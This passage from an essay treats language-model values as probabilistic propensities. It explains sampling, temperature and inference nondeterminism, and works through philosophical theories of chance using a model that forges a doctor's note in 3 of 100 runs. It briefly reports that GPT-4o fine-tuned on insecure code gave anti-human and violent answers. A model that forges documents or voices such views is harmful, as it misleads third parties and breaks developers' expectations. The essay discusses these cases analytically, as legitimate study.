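# Values as Probabilistic Propensities in Language Models

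## What is random about a language model's answer?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, often using people's rankings of sample answers. Researchers commonly describe the finished models as having values, saying for instance that a model values honesty or puts privacy ahead of convenience.

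This way of talking runs into a difficulty because a model may give different answers to the same question, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance. One way to address this is to treat a model's values as propensities, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways with certain probabilities. Judging that idea requires knowing which part of the process is random, since most of it is not.

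### Tokens and scores

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token covers about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*. Each token has an identifying number. In an example from Raschka (2026), software turns the prompt "The capital of Germany is" into five numbers (785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374) and feeds them to the model. This round produces 19846, the number for "Berlin". The software appends "Berlin" to the text and runs the model again on the longer passage. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

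In each round the model itself produces a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Take the opening "The weather today was cold and", and suppose that only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

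| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| grey | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| windy | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a high one spreads it out. The odds between any two tokens are $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so halving the temperature squares the odds. The odds of "overcast" over "windy" are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 55 to 1 at 0.5. At any temperature above zero, the ranking of the tokens stays the same and every token keeps some probability.

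The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula (the Boltzmann distribution) gives the probability that a system is in a particular energy state. The University of New Mexico's teaching text *The temperature parameter* (2026) reports the results of asking one model three times at each of several temperatures to suggest an unconventional name for a cat. At 0.2 all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". At 1.4 they were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews".

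### From probabilities to words

The decoding set-up is the procedure and settings used to pick a token from these probabilities, and temperature is one of the settings. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. People also call it temperature zero because the top token's probability approaches one as $T$ shrinks towards zero, though $T$ cannot be exactly zero in the formula, which divides by it. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.245 comes up in about a quarter of draws.

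Many systems also cut off the unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches $p$. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the draw is between A and B, and C is excluded. Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities of A and B are then 0.6 and 0.4. Truncation sets some probabilities to exactly zero, which temperature above zero never does, and this will matter a good deal for rare behaviour.

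Who chooses these settings depends on the provider. Google Cloud lets programmers set temperature, top-k and top-p, and recommends 1.0 as a starting temperature. Anthropic has steadily narrowed the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to *Request and Response*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation. On models released after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0, according to the tutorial site Real Python. For its newest public model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out all three settings. Outside researchers can therefore observe Fable 5.2 only under the settings Anthropic has picked.

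### From words to behaviour

A person who asks a question gets a whole reply. The probability of that reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and all the tokens already in place. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, set this out formally. With $x$ for the prompt and $w$ for a reply of $n$ tokens,

$$P(w \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

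The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. If a reply has 100 tokens and each had a 90 per cent chance of coming next, the chance of that exact reply is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Even a typical paragraph is unlikely to appear word for word, so the probability of one exact wording is weak evidence of what a model tends to do.

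What does reveal it is the response distribution: the probabilities of all the replies a model could give to one fixed prompt under fixed settings. To get from there to conduct, one sorts the replies by what they amount to and adds up each pile. Wagner and Abend do this for factual answers. The probability that a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with France is the sum of the probabilities of every string that means France. The same sum works for lying, refusing or flattering. Let $\phi$ be a rule that assigns each reply to a kind of behaviour. Then

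$$P(b \mid x) = \sum_{w:\ \phi(w) = b} P(w \mid x)$$

is the behaviour probability, the chance that one sampled reply to the prompt $x$ shows the behaviour $b$.

Suppose that a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get a day off work. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that the model could give only four replies:

| Possible reply | Probability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't write a fake note, but I can help you ask for leave." | 0.60 | refuses |
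| "Sorry, I won't forge a medical document." | 0.33 | refuses |
| "Here is a note you can print." | 0.05 | complies |
| "Which date should the note carry?" | 0.02 | unclear |

The probability of refusal is 0.93, although no single wording has a probability above 0.60. The probability of compliance is 0.05 or 0.07, depending on whether a helpful question about the date counts as going along with the forgery. Whoever writes the rule $\phi$ decides this, so two researchers with different rules can report different behaviour probabilities for the same model and prompt.

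Nobody can list every reply a real model could give, so researchers sample many and count how often each one occurs. Some models reason before they answer, and Fable 5.2 always has this "thinking" switched on. The tokens of the reasoning are also drawn at random, so the probability of a reply is a sum over every train of thought that could have come before it. One early token can change the rest of the reasoning and the reply.

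### Where chance comes in

Chance enters a language model's answer when the software draws a token. The model calculates the scores before that, without any randomness, through a long series of multiplications and additions. These use the text and the model's weights, a set of numbers fixed by training. To draw the token, the software normally uses a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence with no visible pattern. In the weather example, the generator might supply a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "overcast", one from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives "grey", and any other gives "windy".

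A language model produces the same text each time if the seed and everything else stay the same. Cohere, which sells language models, tells customers that repeating a seed will repeat the tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. Google Cloud picks a random seed by default and promises only a "best effort" to return the same response when a customer sets one.

The random draw is separate from the model's weights, so a company can replace it without changing the model. Anthropic did this in 2026 to mark its models' text as machine-made. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a random number ordinarily settles a choice such as "overcast" or "grey". With the watermark, a secret key combined with the few preceding words settles it instead, and anyone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the pattern. Anthropic compares this to playing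 Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves are as good as random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the game. Anthropic saw no effect on the content of the answers in its own tests.

The random draw of tokens can also go wrong without any change to the model's weights. In August and September 2025, Claude users complained of poor answers, which Anthropic attributed to "infrastructure bugs alone", according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). One bug corrupted token generation for Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Another, in the compiler that translates code for the hardware, disrupted the top-k step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, so any assessment of Haiku 3.5's character in that period partly reflected the compiler bug.

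### Why temperature zero still varies

A language model's answers can vary even under greedy decoding, which makes no random draw. Google Cloud warns that at temperature zero "a small amount of variation is still possible", but the variation can be larger than that suggests. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

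A server that handles exactly the same set of requests twice gets exactly the same numbers both times. The usual explanation for variation in a model's scores is that graphics chips run many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but He and colleagues show that the operations that produce the scores do not depend on that order.

Rounding can make a language model's answer vary. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server that hosts a model groups many users' requests into batches, and the chips order their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the token scores for one user's request shift very slightly with other users' traffic. The shift matters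 only when the two leading tokens are almost tied, but then it can reverse their order, and every later token builds on a different text. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number and version of the graphics chips as sources of randomness besides batch size. It identifies reasoning models as especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. Providers of hosted models do not promise to remove this randomness. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), quotes Anthropic's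 documentation as saying that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

The split between 992 and 8 reflects how busy the server was, not the model's odds for the two phrases, because greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token. At most, the split shows that the two phrases had nearly equal scores at that point. Under ordinary sampling, a split does follow the probabilities that the weights and settings produce, so it carries information about the model that a split at temperature zero does not.

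### Ninety-seven refusals and three forged notes

Here, a system values something if it is disposed to favour it, protect it and trade other things off against it across a range of situations. A disposition is a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break when struck. A system can meet this definition of valuing whether or not it feels anything.

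Suppose a researcher sends the request for a forged doctor's note 100 times at a temperature of 1, and the model refuses in 97 runs and writes the note in 3. Suppose also that many thousands of further runs keep the same proportions. The weights, prompt and settings are the same in every run, so apart from occasional rounding differences, only the random numbers change. Someone who correctly read one of the 97 refusals would conclude that the model cares about not helping with forgery, and someone who correctly read one of the other 3 transcripts would conclude that it does not.

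The rate of forgery also depends on the sampling settings. If the outcome depended on a single opening token with two candidates, halving the temperature would cut the forgeries to about one run in a thousand, and a top-p of 0.95 would eliminate them, without any change to the weights. One could say that the model holds the value but occasionally fails to act on it, that it holds the value weakly, or that the tendency to refuse 97 times in 100 is itself the value, with nothing further behind it. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what the 3 per cent is a property of, since any single run ends in either a refusal or a forged note.

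## What does it mean to call a probability a propensity?

Philosophers argued about what a chance is a property of long before language models existed, usually with a die as their example. Someone who says that a die has a 1/6 chance of landing six may mean that sixes make up one-sixth of the throws, that one should have that much confidence in getting a six, or that the die and the way people throw it have a tendency of that strength to produce a six. The 3 per cent figure for forged doctor's notes can be read in the same three ways. The choice of reading determines whether a model that has answered a prompt once, or never, has any particular chance of refusing it.

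### Counting, expecting and tending

A frequentist identifies the chance with a share of outcomes. In the simplest version these are the throws that actually happen, and the results are odd. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, its chance of heads comes out as 0 or 1, however fair it is. A coin that nobody tosses has no chance of heads at all, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Frequentists such as Richard von Mises therefore turned to endless imaginary runs of throws and defined the chance as the value at which the share of sixes would settle:

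$$P(\text{six}) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{number of sixes in the first } n \text{ throws}}{n}$$

Von Mises accepted that, on this definition, one person's "probability of death" has no meaning. By the same reasoning, a single run of a prompt has no probability of ending in a refusal.

A degree of belief belongs to a person. Someone who believes to degree 1/6 that a die will land on six will pay up to a sixth of a pound for a ticket that is worth a pound if it does. Someone who has seen a gambler slip a weight into the die should pay a different price. Similarly, a newcomer might put the chance that a model will forge a note at 50 per cent, while a tester who has read ten thousand transcripts puts it at 3 per cent, even though the model behaves the same for both of them.

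On the propensity reading, a probability describes a tendency in a physical arrangement. The word is older than the theory. *Propensity Representations of Probability* cites a question from 1660 about why certain plants have "a propensity of sending forth roots". In 1910 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that a die with a one-third chance of showing a number divisible by three has a certain "would-be", a property "quite analogous to any habit that a man might have". Just as a person with a habit of locking the front door still has it while asleep, a die keeps its would-be while it sits in a drawer. Peirce thought that only an endless series of throws could express the would-be fully, with the share of threes and sixes drifting above and below one-third. But he added in *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (reprinted 1978) that an endless series of acts is not itself a would-be.

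### A few fair throws among many loaded ones

Karl Popper wanted an account of probability that made sense for single events. Physicists say a particular radium atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying within 1,600 years, and that atom will decay only once. In papers from 1957 and 1959, Popper proposed that such a chance is a propensity of the whole experimental arrangement. Peirce had earlier used the example of a die and attributed the propensity to the die alone.

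One of Popper's arguments for propensities does not rely on quantum physics. Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, recounts it with a die loaded to land six a quarter of the time. Someone makes a very long series of throws with this die and slips in one or two throws of a fair one. Sixes make up almost exactly a quarter of the series, so a frequentist who goes by the series has to say that the chance of a six on a fair throw was 1/4. But the chance was surely 1/6, because the die was fair.

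The same argument applies to a log of model calls. Suppose a company has logged 100,000 runs of the request for a forged doctor's note, 99,998 of them at a temperature of 1 and the other two at 0.5. If a single opening token decides the outcome, as assumed earlier, the model forges the note 3 times in 100 at a temperature of 1 and about once in 1,000 at 0.5. But forgeries make up 3 per cent of the log, so anyone who takes that frequency as the chance for every run will assign 3 per cent to the two runs at 0.5, which is about thirty times too high.

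A frequentist can reply that the analyst should have split the log by temperature. This is good advice, but it leaves a sub-log of two runs, in which the share of forgeries can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The advice also needs a reason, since one could just as well split the log by weekday or by the first letter of the user's name. Popper's reason would be that temperature, unlike the user's initial, is among the conditions that generate the reply. Eagle rejects the propensity view but concedes that it can explain why this way of sorting makes sense, which frequentism cannot. The sorting also matters in practice. If half the runs in a log were at temperature 1 and half at 0.5, forgeries would make up about 1.5 per cent of the log, which is not the rate at either temperature.

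### A prompt that someone runs once

Propensity theorists disagree about what a set-up has a tendency to produce. Donald Gillies and Ian Hacking hold long-run theories. For Gillies, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce, over a long series of repetitions, frequencies roughly equal to the probabilities. Ronald Giere holds a single-case theory, as Popper did by 1990. In this theory, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion.

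The 3 per cent means different things in the two kinds of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a fair die, and the same contrast applies to the forged note. On a long-run theory, the set-up has a very strong tendency to forge about 3 notes in every 100 runs, and the 3 per cent describes what that tendency produces. For Giere, the set-up has a weak tendency to forge a note on each run, and the 3 per cent measures the strength of that tendency.

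Suppose someone sends the prompt once, gets a refusal and never sends it again. For Giere, that run had a tendency of strength 0.03 to end in a forged note. Gillies can say that the run was of a kind that yields forgeries 3 per cent of the time, but assigning 3 per cent to the run itself takes an extra assumption, as Eagle observes of long-run theories in general. Gillies's account is enough for a researcher who tests models by repeating prompts thousands of times. Someone about to let a model act once, on something that matters, would want a probability for that single run, which Giere's account provides.

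D. H. Mellor proposed a different single-case theory, which suits language models better than it suits dice. For Mellor, a set-up has a property that makes it reasonable to expect the outcomes in certain proportions. The property rests on ordinary physical features, such as the symmetry of a die, and every trial displays it completely. Eagle objected that he could not see what one throw displays beyond whatever feature supports the long-run frequencies. One run of a language model does display something more, because the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before the software draws one. But each run includes these probabilities only for the reply actually produced. If a reply begins with "Sorry", the model does not calculate what would have followed "Here".

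Token probabilities also weaken Gillies's objection that claims about single-case propensities are untestable and so "metaphysical rather than scientific". People have to judge a die mostly by its throws and appearance, but when a model's weights are public, a researcher can read the token probabilities for one run without repeating it.

### Is the word empty?

Critics say that propensities explain chances no better than the medical candidate in a Molière comedy explains why opium puts people to sleep when he says it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Christopher Hitchcock, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that the label tells people very little about what it names. Eagle argues that propensity theorists face a dilemma. Either they stipulate that a new kind of physical property exists, which is no argument for it, or they give whatever underlies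 probabilities a new name that even a frequentist could adopt.

How much this objection weakens talk of a model's propensities depends on whether they are propensities to produce tokens or to behave in certain ways. A propensity to produce a token consists in the weights, the prompt and the settings, combined by a known formula. A researcher who has the model's score for each token can therefore calculate in advance how halving the temperature will change the probabilities, which no one could work out from the word "propensity" alone.

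The formula also answers a related objection. Hitchcock and Eagle ask why a physical tendency should obey the axioms of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one. People who read probabilities as degrees of belief can reply that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Propensity theorists have no comparable argument for dice, but softmax always produces token probabilities that obey the axioms.

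The complaint mostly holds for conduct. Saying "the model refused because it has a propensity to refuse" explains no more than saying opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Researchers generally cannot tell from a model's weights why it forges 3 notes in 100 rather than 1. For now, a behavioural propensity is a quantity that people can measure but not explain. Such a measurement can still be useful, since doctors knew what dose of opium would put a patient to sleep long before anyone knew why.

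### Frequencies, classes and blocked tendencies

Rosenthal objects in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* that long-run theories presuppose a guaranteed connection between chances and frequencies, and that none exists. A fair coin could land heads for ever. A model with a 3 per cent chance of forging on each run has about a 5 per cent chance of producing no forgeries in 100 independent runs, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. One can answer that a forgery rate far from 3 per cent becomes very improbable as the number of runs grows. That is true, but it relies on the notion of probability that the theory was supposed to define, and Eagle calls it circular.

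Giere's theory does not define propensities by frequencies, so it needs an explanation of why someone who knows that a tendency has a strength of 0.03 should expect about 3 forgeries in 100 runs. David Lewis thought that nothing counts as chance unless knowing it can guide belief in this way. His Principal Principle holds, roughly, that a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no better information, should believe in the outcome to that degree. In a language model, a tendency's strength is linked to the expected frequency because engineers built the sampler to draw tokens at the calculated rates, and anyone with access can check whether it does.

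Another of Eagle's arguments is that an event belongs to many classes at once. A run of the forgery prompt is also a run of a request for a fake document and a run on a Tuesday, and each class has its own frequency of refusals. Eagle argues that long-run theories inherit this problem from frequentism because every set of conditions defines a long run. Single-case theories like Giere's avoid it only by putting each event in its own class, which leaves no way to learn about one event from another.

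Language models suit the propensity interpretation about as well as any case could, because a programmer can send the same tokens to the same weights under the same settings a million times, with only small rounding differences, while nobody can throw a die exactly the same way twice. Specifying the conditions becomes a problem again when someone moves from one prompt to a category such as "requests for forged documents", because a person has to decide which prompts count.

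Eagle also worries about tendencies that never show. Philosophers have imagined a fragile glass that toughens the instant something strikes it. The closest chatbot equivalent is a filter that deletes any forged note from the model's drafts before the user sees it. The model still tends to write such notes, but the tendency never shows in the replies users receive. An engineer can detect it by reading the drafts, so the worry applies only where nobody could separate the tendency from whatever blocks it. Eagle argues that the evidence in such a case would always mislead.

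### Running the probability backwards

Paul Humphreys published the best-known objection in 1985. Tendencies run from causes to effects, but conditional probabilities can be calculated in either direction. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient. Yet Bayes' theorem uses the probability of a positive test given illness to calculate the probability of illness given a positive test.

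Take a chatbot that receives only two prompts. Prompt F asks for a forged doctor's note, and the model refuses it with a probability of 0.97. Prompt H asks for help with an honest letter requesting a day off, and the model refuses it, by mistake, with a probability of 0.02. If 10 per cent of the messages are F, the probability that a refused message was F is

$$P(F \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.97 \times 0.10}{0.97 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.097}{0.115} \approx 0.84$$

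The 0.97 can be a propensity, because sending F to the model causes a refusal 97 times in 100. The 0.84 cannot be one, because the prompt came before the refusal, and a refusal cannot cause the message that provoked it. The 0.84 also depends on how often people send F, which the model does not influence. If only 1 per cent of the messages were F, the same calculation would give 0.0097/0.0295, or about 0.33, even though the model's behavior had not changed. Humphreys concluded that propensities do not obey the standard calculus of probability.

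Humphreys also derived a contradiction from the case of a photon that may or may not pass through a half-silvered mirror. The same argument applies to a reply that a model is generating. Suppose a reply has a 0.03 probability of opening with "Here", and the model completes a forged note only in replies that open this way. Nothing later in the reply can affect the chance of its opening token, so the chance of "Here" given a completed note should still be 0.03. But every reply with a completed note opened with "Here", so that chance must also be 1, which contradicts the first value.

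The essay *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* traces the contradiction to the word "given", which has two jobs here. It can name the set-up that produces an outcome, as in the chance of a six given a throw. A clearer notation puts the set-up in an index, $P_{\text{throw}}(\text{six})$. "Given" can also narrow attention to some of the outcomes of a single set-up. The chance of a two given an even number is then a ratio inside the throwing set-up:

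$$P_{\text{throw}}(2 \mid \text{even}) = \frac{P_{\text{throw}}(2 \text{ and even})}{P_{\text{throw}}(\text{even})} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The forgery set-up has a 0.03 chance of producing "Here", whatever happens afterwards. All the completed notes it produces open with "Here". These are different quantities, so there is no contradiction. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Suárez also argues that we should use indexed probabilities rather than conditional ones to represent the chances in which propensities show themselves.

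The prompt $x$ in a language model's behaviour probability $P(b \mid x)$ is therefore an index, and the notation could as well be $P_x(b)$. Nobody needs to know the probability that users send $x$, and there may be no such probability. Eagle makes the same point about a coin, which has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads when someone tosses it but no obvious chance of being tossed. We can still calculate conditional probabilities among replies to the same prompt as ratios. In the earlier table of four replies to the forgery request, "Sorry, I won't forge a medical document" had a probability of 0.33 and refusals had a total of 0.93, so the probability of that reply given a refusal is 0.33/0.93, or about 0.35.

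Even the 0.84 becomes an ordinary ratio if the set-up includes whatever sends the prompts. A test program that picks F one time in ten and passes it to the model has a tendency to produce pairs of prompts and replies, and F appears in 84 per cent of the pairs that contain a refusal. The figure then describes the test program and the model together. Eagle objects that this sort of propensity is little more than the probability calculus restated. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, adds that a different set of axioms can resolve Humphreys' paradox, but that a more general problem remains because the mathematics sometimes assigns conditional probabilities to events with no propensity relation between them.

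These are good objections to the claim that propensities and probabilities are the same thing. *Propensities and pragmatism* recommends giving up that claim and returning to Peirce's view that a "would-be" is a property of the die, which shows in the proportions of its outcomes. This view is enough for talking about a model's propensities. A propensity to refuse is a disposition of the set-up, and the 0.97 is the rate at which the set-up produces refusals.

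### Does a seeded sampler have propensities?

Unlike Humphreys's photon, a sampler that runs on a pseudorandom generator is predictable in principle, because repeating the seed repeats the reply. So the chance of a forged note in any one run seems always to have been 0 or 1.

Giere and Mellor both tie propensities to genuine indeterminism, and Giere treats the chances of classical physics as a useful fiction. Popper tried to keep propensities for large-scale events by holding that these events are not deterministic either. Eagle finds this ad hoc, and it would not help with a pseudorandom number generator, whose every output follows from its seed. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. One of his reasons is that an event with some chance of happening must be possible given the past and the laws of nature, and a deterministic world has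 only one future compatible with them.

One argument for chance in deterministic systems is that people learned the concept from dice and roulette wheels. Eagle argues that it would be strange to discover that these involve no chance. Another argument is that statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and the behaviour of gases, successfully uses probabilities alongside deterministic laws.

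Barry Loewer argues that there can be chances in a deterministic world. He builds on Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the summary of all events that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit. That summary can include a probability distribution over possible starting conditions, even if everything afterwards is deterministic. However, Loewer does not call these chances propensities, and he agrees that in a deterministic world one state's tendency to cause another cannot have an intermediate strength. Luke Glynn also defends deterministic chances. The laws of a science such as genetics may give an event a chance of 1/4 while the fundamental laws give it a chance of 0 or 1, and Glynn sees no conflict because each chance is relative to its own level.

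A run of a seeded sampler can be described at two levels, with or without the seed. Suppose the generator accepts a million seeds and 30,000 of them lead to a forged note. The chance of forgery is 0 or 1 if the description includes the seed, and 3 per cent if it doesn't. The 30,000 doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, because it follows by arithmetic from the weights, the prompt, the settings and the generator.

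This still leaves open why the seeds that people actually use should land among those 30,000 in the right proportion. Henri Poincaré worked on the corresponding problem for systems like the roulette wheel. Small differences in how hard a croupier pushes the wheel change the result so much that almost any pattern of pushes gives nearly the same proportions of red and black. A good pseudorandom generator scrambles its seeds in a comparable way, so it should make no practical difference whether a company takes them from a clock or a counter. But someone who looked up the results before choosing the seeds could get a forged note every time.

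### What holds on either view

Suppose an engineer replaces the pseudorandom generator with a device that counts radioactive decays. The weights, prompt and temperature stay the same, the model still refuses 97 times in 100, and no user can tell the difference. Anyone who agrees with Schaffer and holds a single-case theory has to say that the set-up now has propensities it lacked before. That may be true, but the swap changes nothing that people want to know when they ask about a model's values.

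A reader with no opinion on deterministic chance can therefore accept that the weights, prompt and settings determine a response distribution, even for prompts nobody has ever sent. That reader can also accept that the results of runs with fresh seeds will very probably come close to this distribution as they accumulate, and that anyone who does not know the next run's seed should give a forged note a probability of 0.03. Together these claims describe a disposition in the ordinary sense, like fragility, because the model produces forged notes at a rate of 3 per cent when the seed varies. Gillies's long-run propensity is very close to this, and it does not require any single draw to be undetermined.

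The debate does matter for statements about one run. If a refusal was logged with its seed, we can safely say that the set-up behind it forges notes 3 per cent of the time. But Schaffer and Glynn would still disagree about whether the model could have forged one on that occasion, with that seed.

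## Does the propensity belong to the model or to the whole set-up?

The 3 per cent chance of a forged doctor's note depends on the prompt and the settings as well as on the weights, even though people usually speak of a model's values as belonging to the model. The weights, prompt and settings often come from different people. One company trains a model, and thousands of others write their own prompts for it and, where the provider allows it, choose the temperature.

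### A penny on soft sand

Popper (1983) argued in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that the tendency to land heads half the time belongs to the tossing of a penny, not to the penny itself. A penny that drops on soft sand or mud can come to rest on its edge, so heads turns up less often there than on a tennis court. Popper compared propensities to Newtonian forces, which hold between at least two things.

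Researchers sort a log of runs by temperature because temperature can change how often a response appears. If the conditions produce that frequency, the probability is a property of the conditions.

The forgery prompt involves more parts than a coin toss. The developer supplies the weights. The input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator (the business that builds a service on the model), followed by the conversation so far and the new request. The decoding set-up and a source of random numbers then turn the model's scores into words. Changing any of these parts can change the probabilities of the possible responses, as the sand changes the probabilities for the penny.

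Popper came to think that everything able to influence an event contributes to its propensity. For a coin toss, that includes the thumb, the air and, in principle, much of the universe. The influences on a language model's reply are easier to list. Apart from rounding differences, outside events can affect the reply only by changing the weights, the input text, the settings or the random numbers, so a user's fever matters only if it changes what the user types.

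### Turning down the temperature

The tendency could belong to any of at least four things. Suppose an operator runs a letter-writing service for office staff and lowers the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, which cuts forgeries from 3 in 100 runs to about 1 in 1,000.

| Candidate | What it consists of | What the lower temperature did |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training fixed | Nothing. The same disposition now shows under a different condition |
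| The deployed system | Weights, decoding set-up and system prompt | Replaced a system with a propensity of 0.03 by one with a propensity of 0.001 |
| The character | The personality that the replies present, such as a helpful assistant | Made the character more consistent, or made a different character rarer |
| One conversation | A single exchange, from first message to last | Changed the odds for every later token, but nothing that had already happened |

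Suppose the model plays a dutiful assistant in 98 runs out of 100 and a reckless fixer in the other 2. The assistant forges a note in 1 per cent of its runs, and the fixer forges one in all of its runs. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 3 per cent, and the fixer accounts for two-thirds of the forgeries. If a single opening token decides which character appears, the odds against the fixer are 49 to 1. An operator who halves the temperature squares those odds, to about 2,400 to 1. The fixer is then much rarer, but it still forges a note whenever it appears. The overall rate of 3 per cent doesn't separate how often each character appears from what each one does.

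Assigning the propensity to a single conversation raises a different difficulty. If the first token settles the outcome, the conversation has a 0.03 chance of ending in a forged note only until that token appears, after which the chance is 0 or 1. On this view, each of a hundred runs has its own propensity, and 97 of them ended in refusal and 3 in a forged note. The 3 per cent describes the set-up they shared before they diverged.

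### The case for the weights

The weights determine what happens under every setting, including settings that nobody has tried. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for all the text that goes in and $s$ for the decoding set-up. The weights then fix a function

$$f_\theta : (x, s) \mapsto P_{\theta, s}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

which gives a response distribution for each pair of text and settings. When the operator lowers the temperature, $s$ changes and the function does not. A glass is comparable. It breaks if someone drops it on stone and usually survives a fall onto carpet, and it is equally fragile in both cases. A careful waiter breaks fewer glasses without making any of them tougher. Some philosophers of physics take a similar line against Popper, holding that a quantum system has its propensities whatever the experiment, and that only the way they show depends on the apparatus.

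The weights also matter most for predicting how a model will behave in a new use. An operator can bring the rate of forged documents close to zero with a system prompt that forbids them, but the next company to use the same weights starts without that prompt.

Changing a model's weights can also change its behavior across unrelated prompts. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the resulting model expressed anti-human views and gave violent recommendations in reply to general questions, while control models fine-tuned on secure code did not. No operator had asked for this, so the change in tendency must lie in the weights.

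### What the weights leave open

A model's weights produce no text without a prompt and a way to pick tokens, but this is a weak reason to deny that the propensity belongs to the model, since a glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard.

A more serious problem is that the function assigns a response distribution to every possible text, including a system prompt that instructs the model to play a professional forger. The same weights therefore have a strong tendency to refuse under one text and perhaps a strong tendency to comply under another. Nothing in the function identifies either tendency as what the model values, because a disposition to produce an output given the right input is no sign of valuing that output.

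One could average over prompts, but that requires a list of prompts and a frequency for each. The result would then depend partly on what people send, as does the chance that a refused message was a request for forgery.

Beckmann and Butlin set out three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for denying that the model is what has beliefs and desires. First, a model, understood as the function defined by an architecture and weights, is an abstract object that may never run anywhere. Second, it does not change during a conversation, as a conversation partner would. Third, it behaves so differently from one context to the next that no single character describes it.

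Only the last of these gives much reason to doubt that a propensity belongs to the weights. Something abstract can still fix probabilities, and a disposition is supposed to persist while its effects come and go. Inconsistent behavior matters because the claim that "the model values honesty" is supposed to help people predict what the model will do.

Popper and the defender of the weights can therefore both be right. A probability such as 3 per cent belongs to the whole arrangement and has no meaning until someone specifies the text and settings, but the function from arrangements to probabilities belongs to the weights. "This model forges 3 notes in 100" is incomplete in the same way as "this penny lands heads half the time", and both are harmless when everyone knows which conditions the speaker means.

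### Which entity has the desires?

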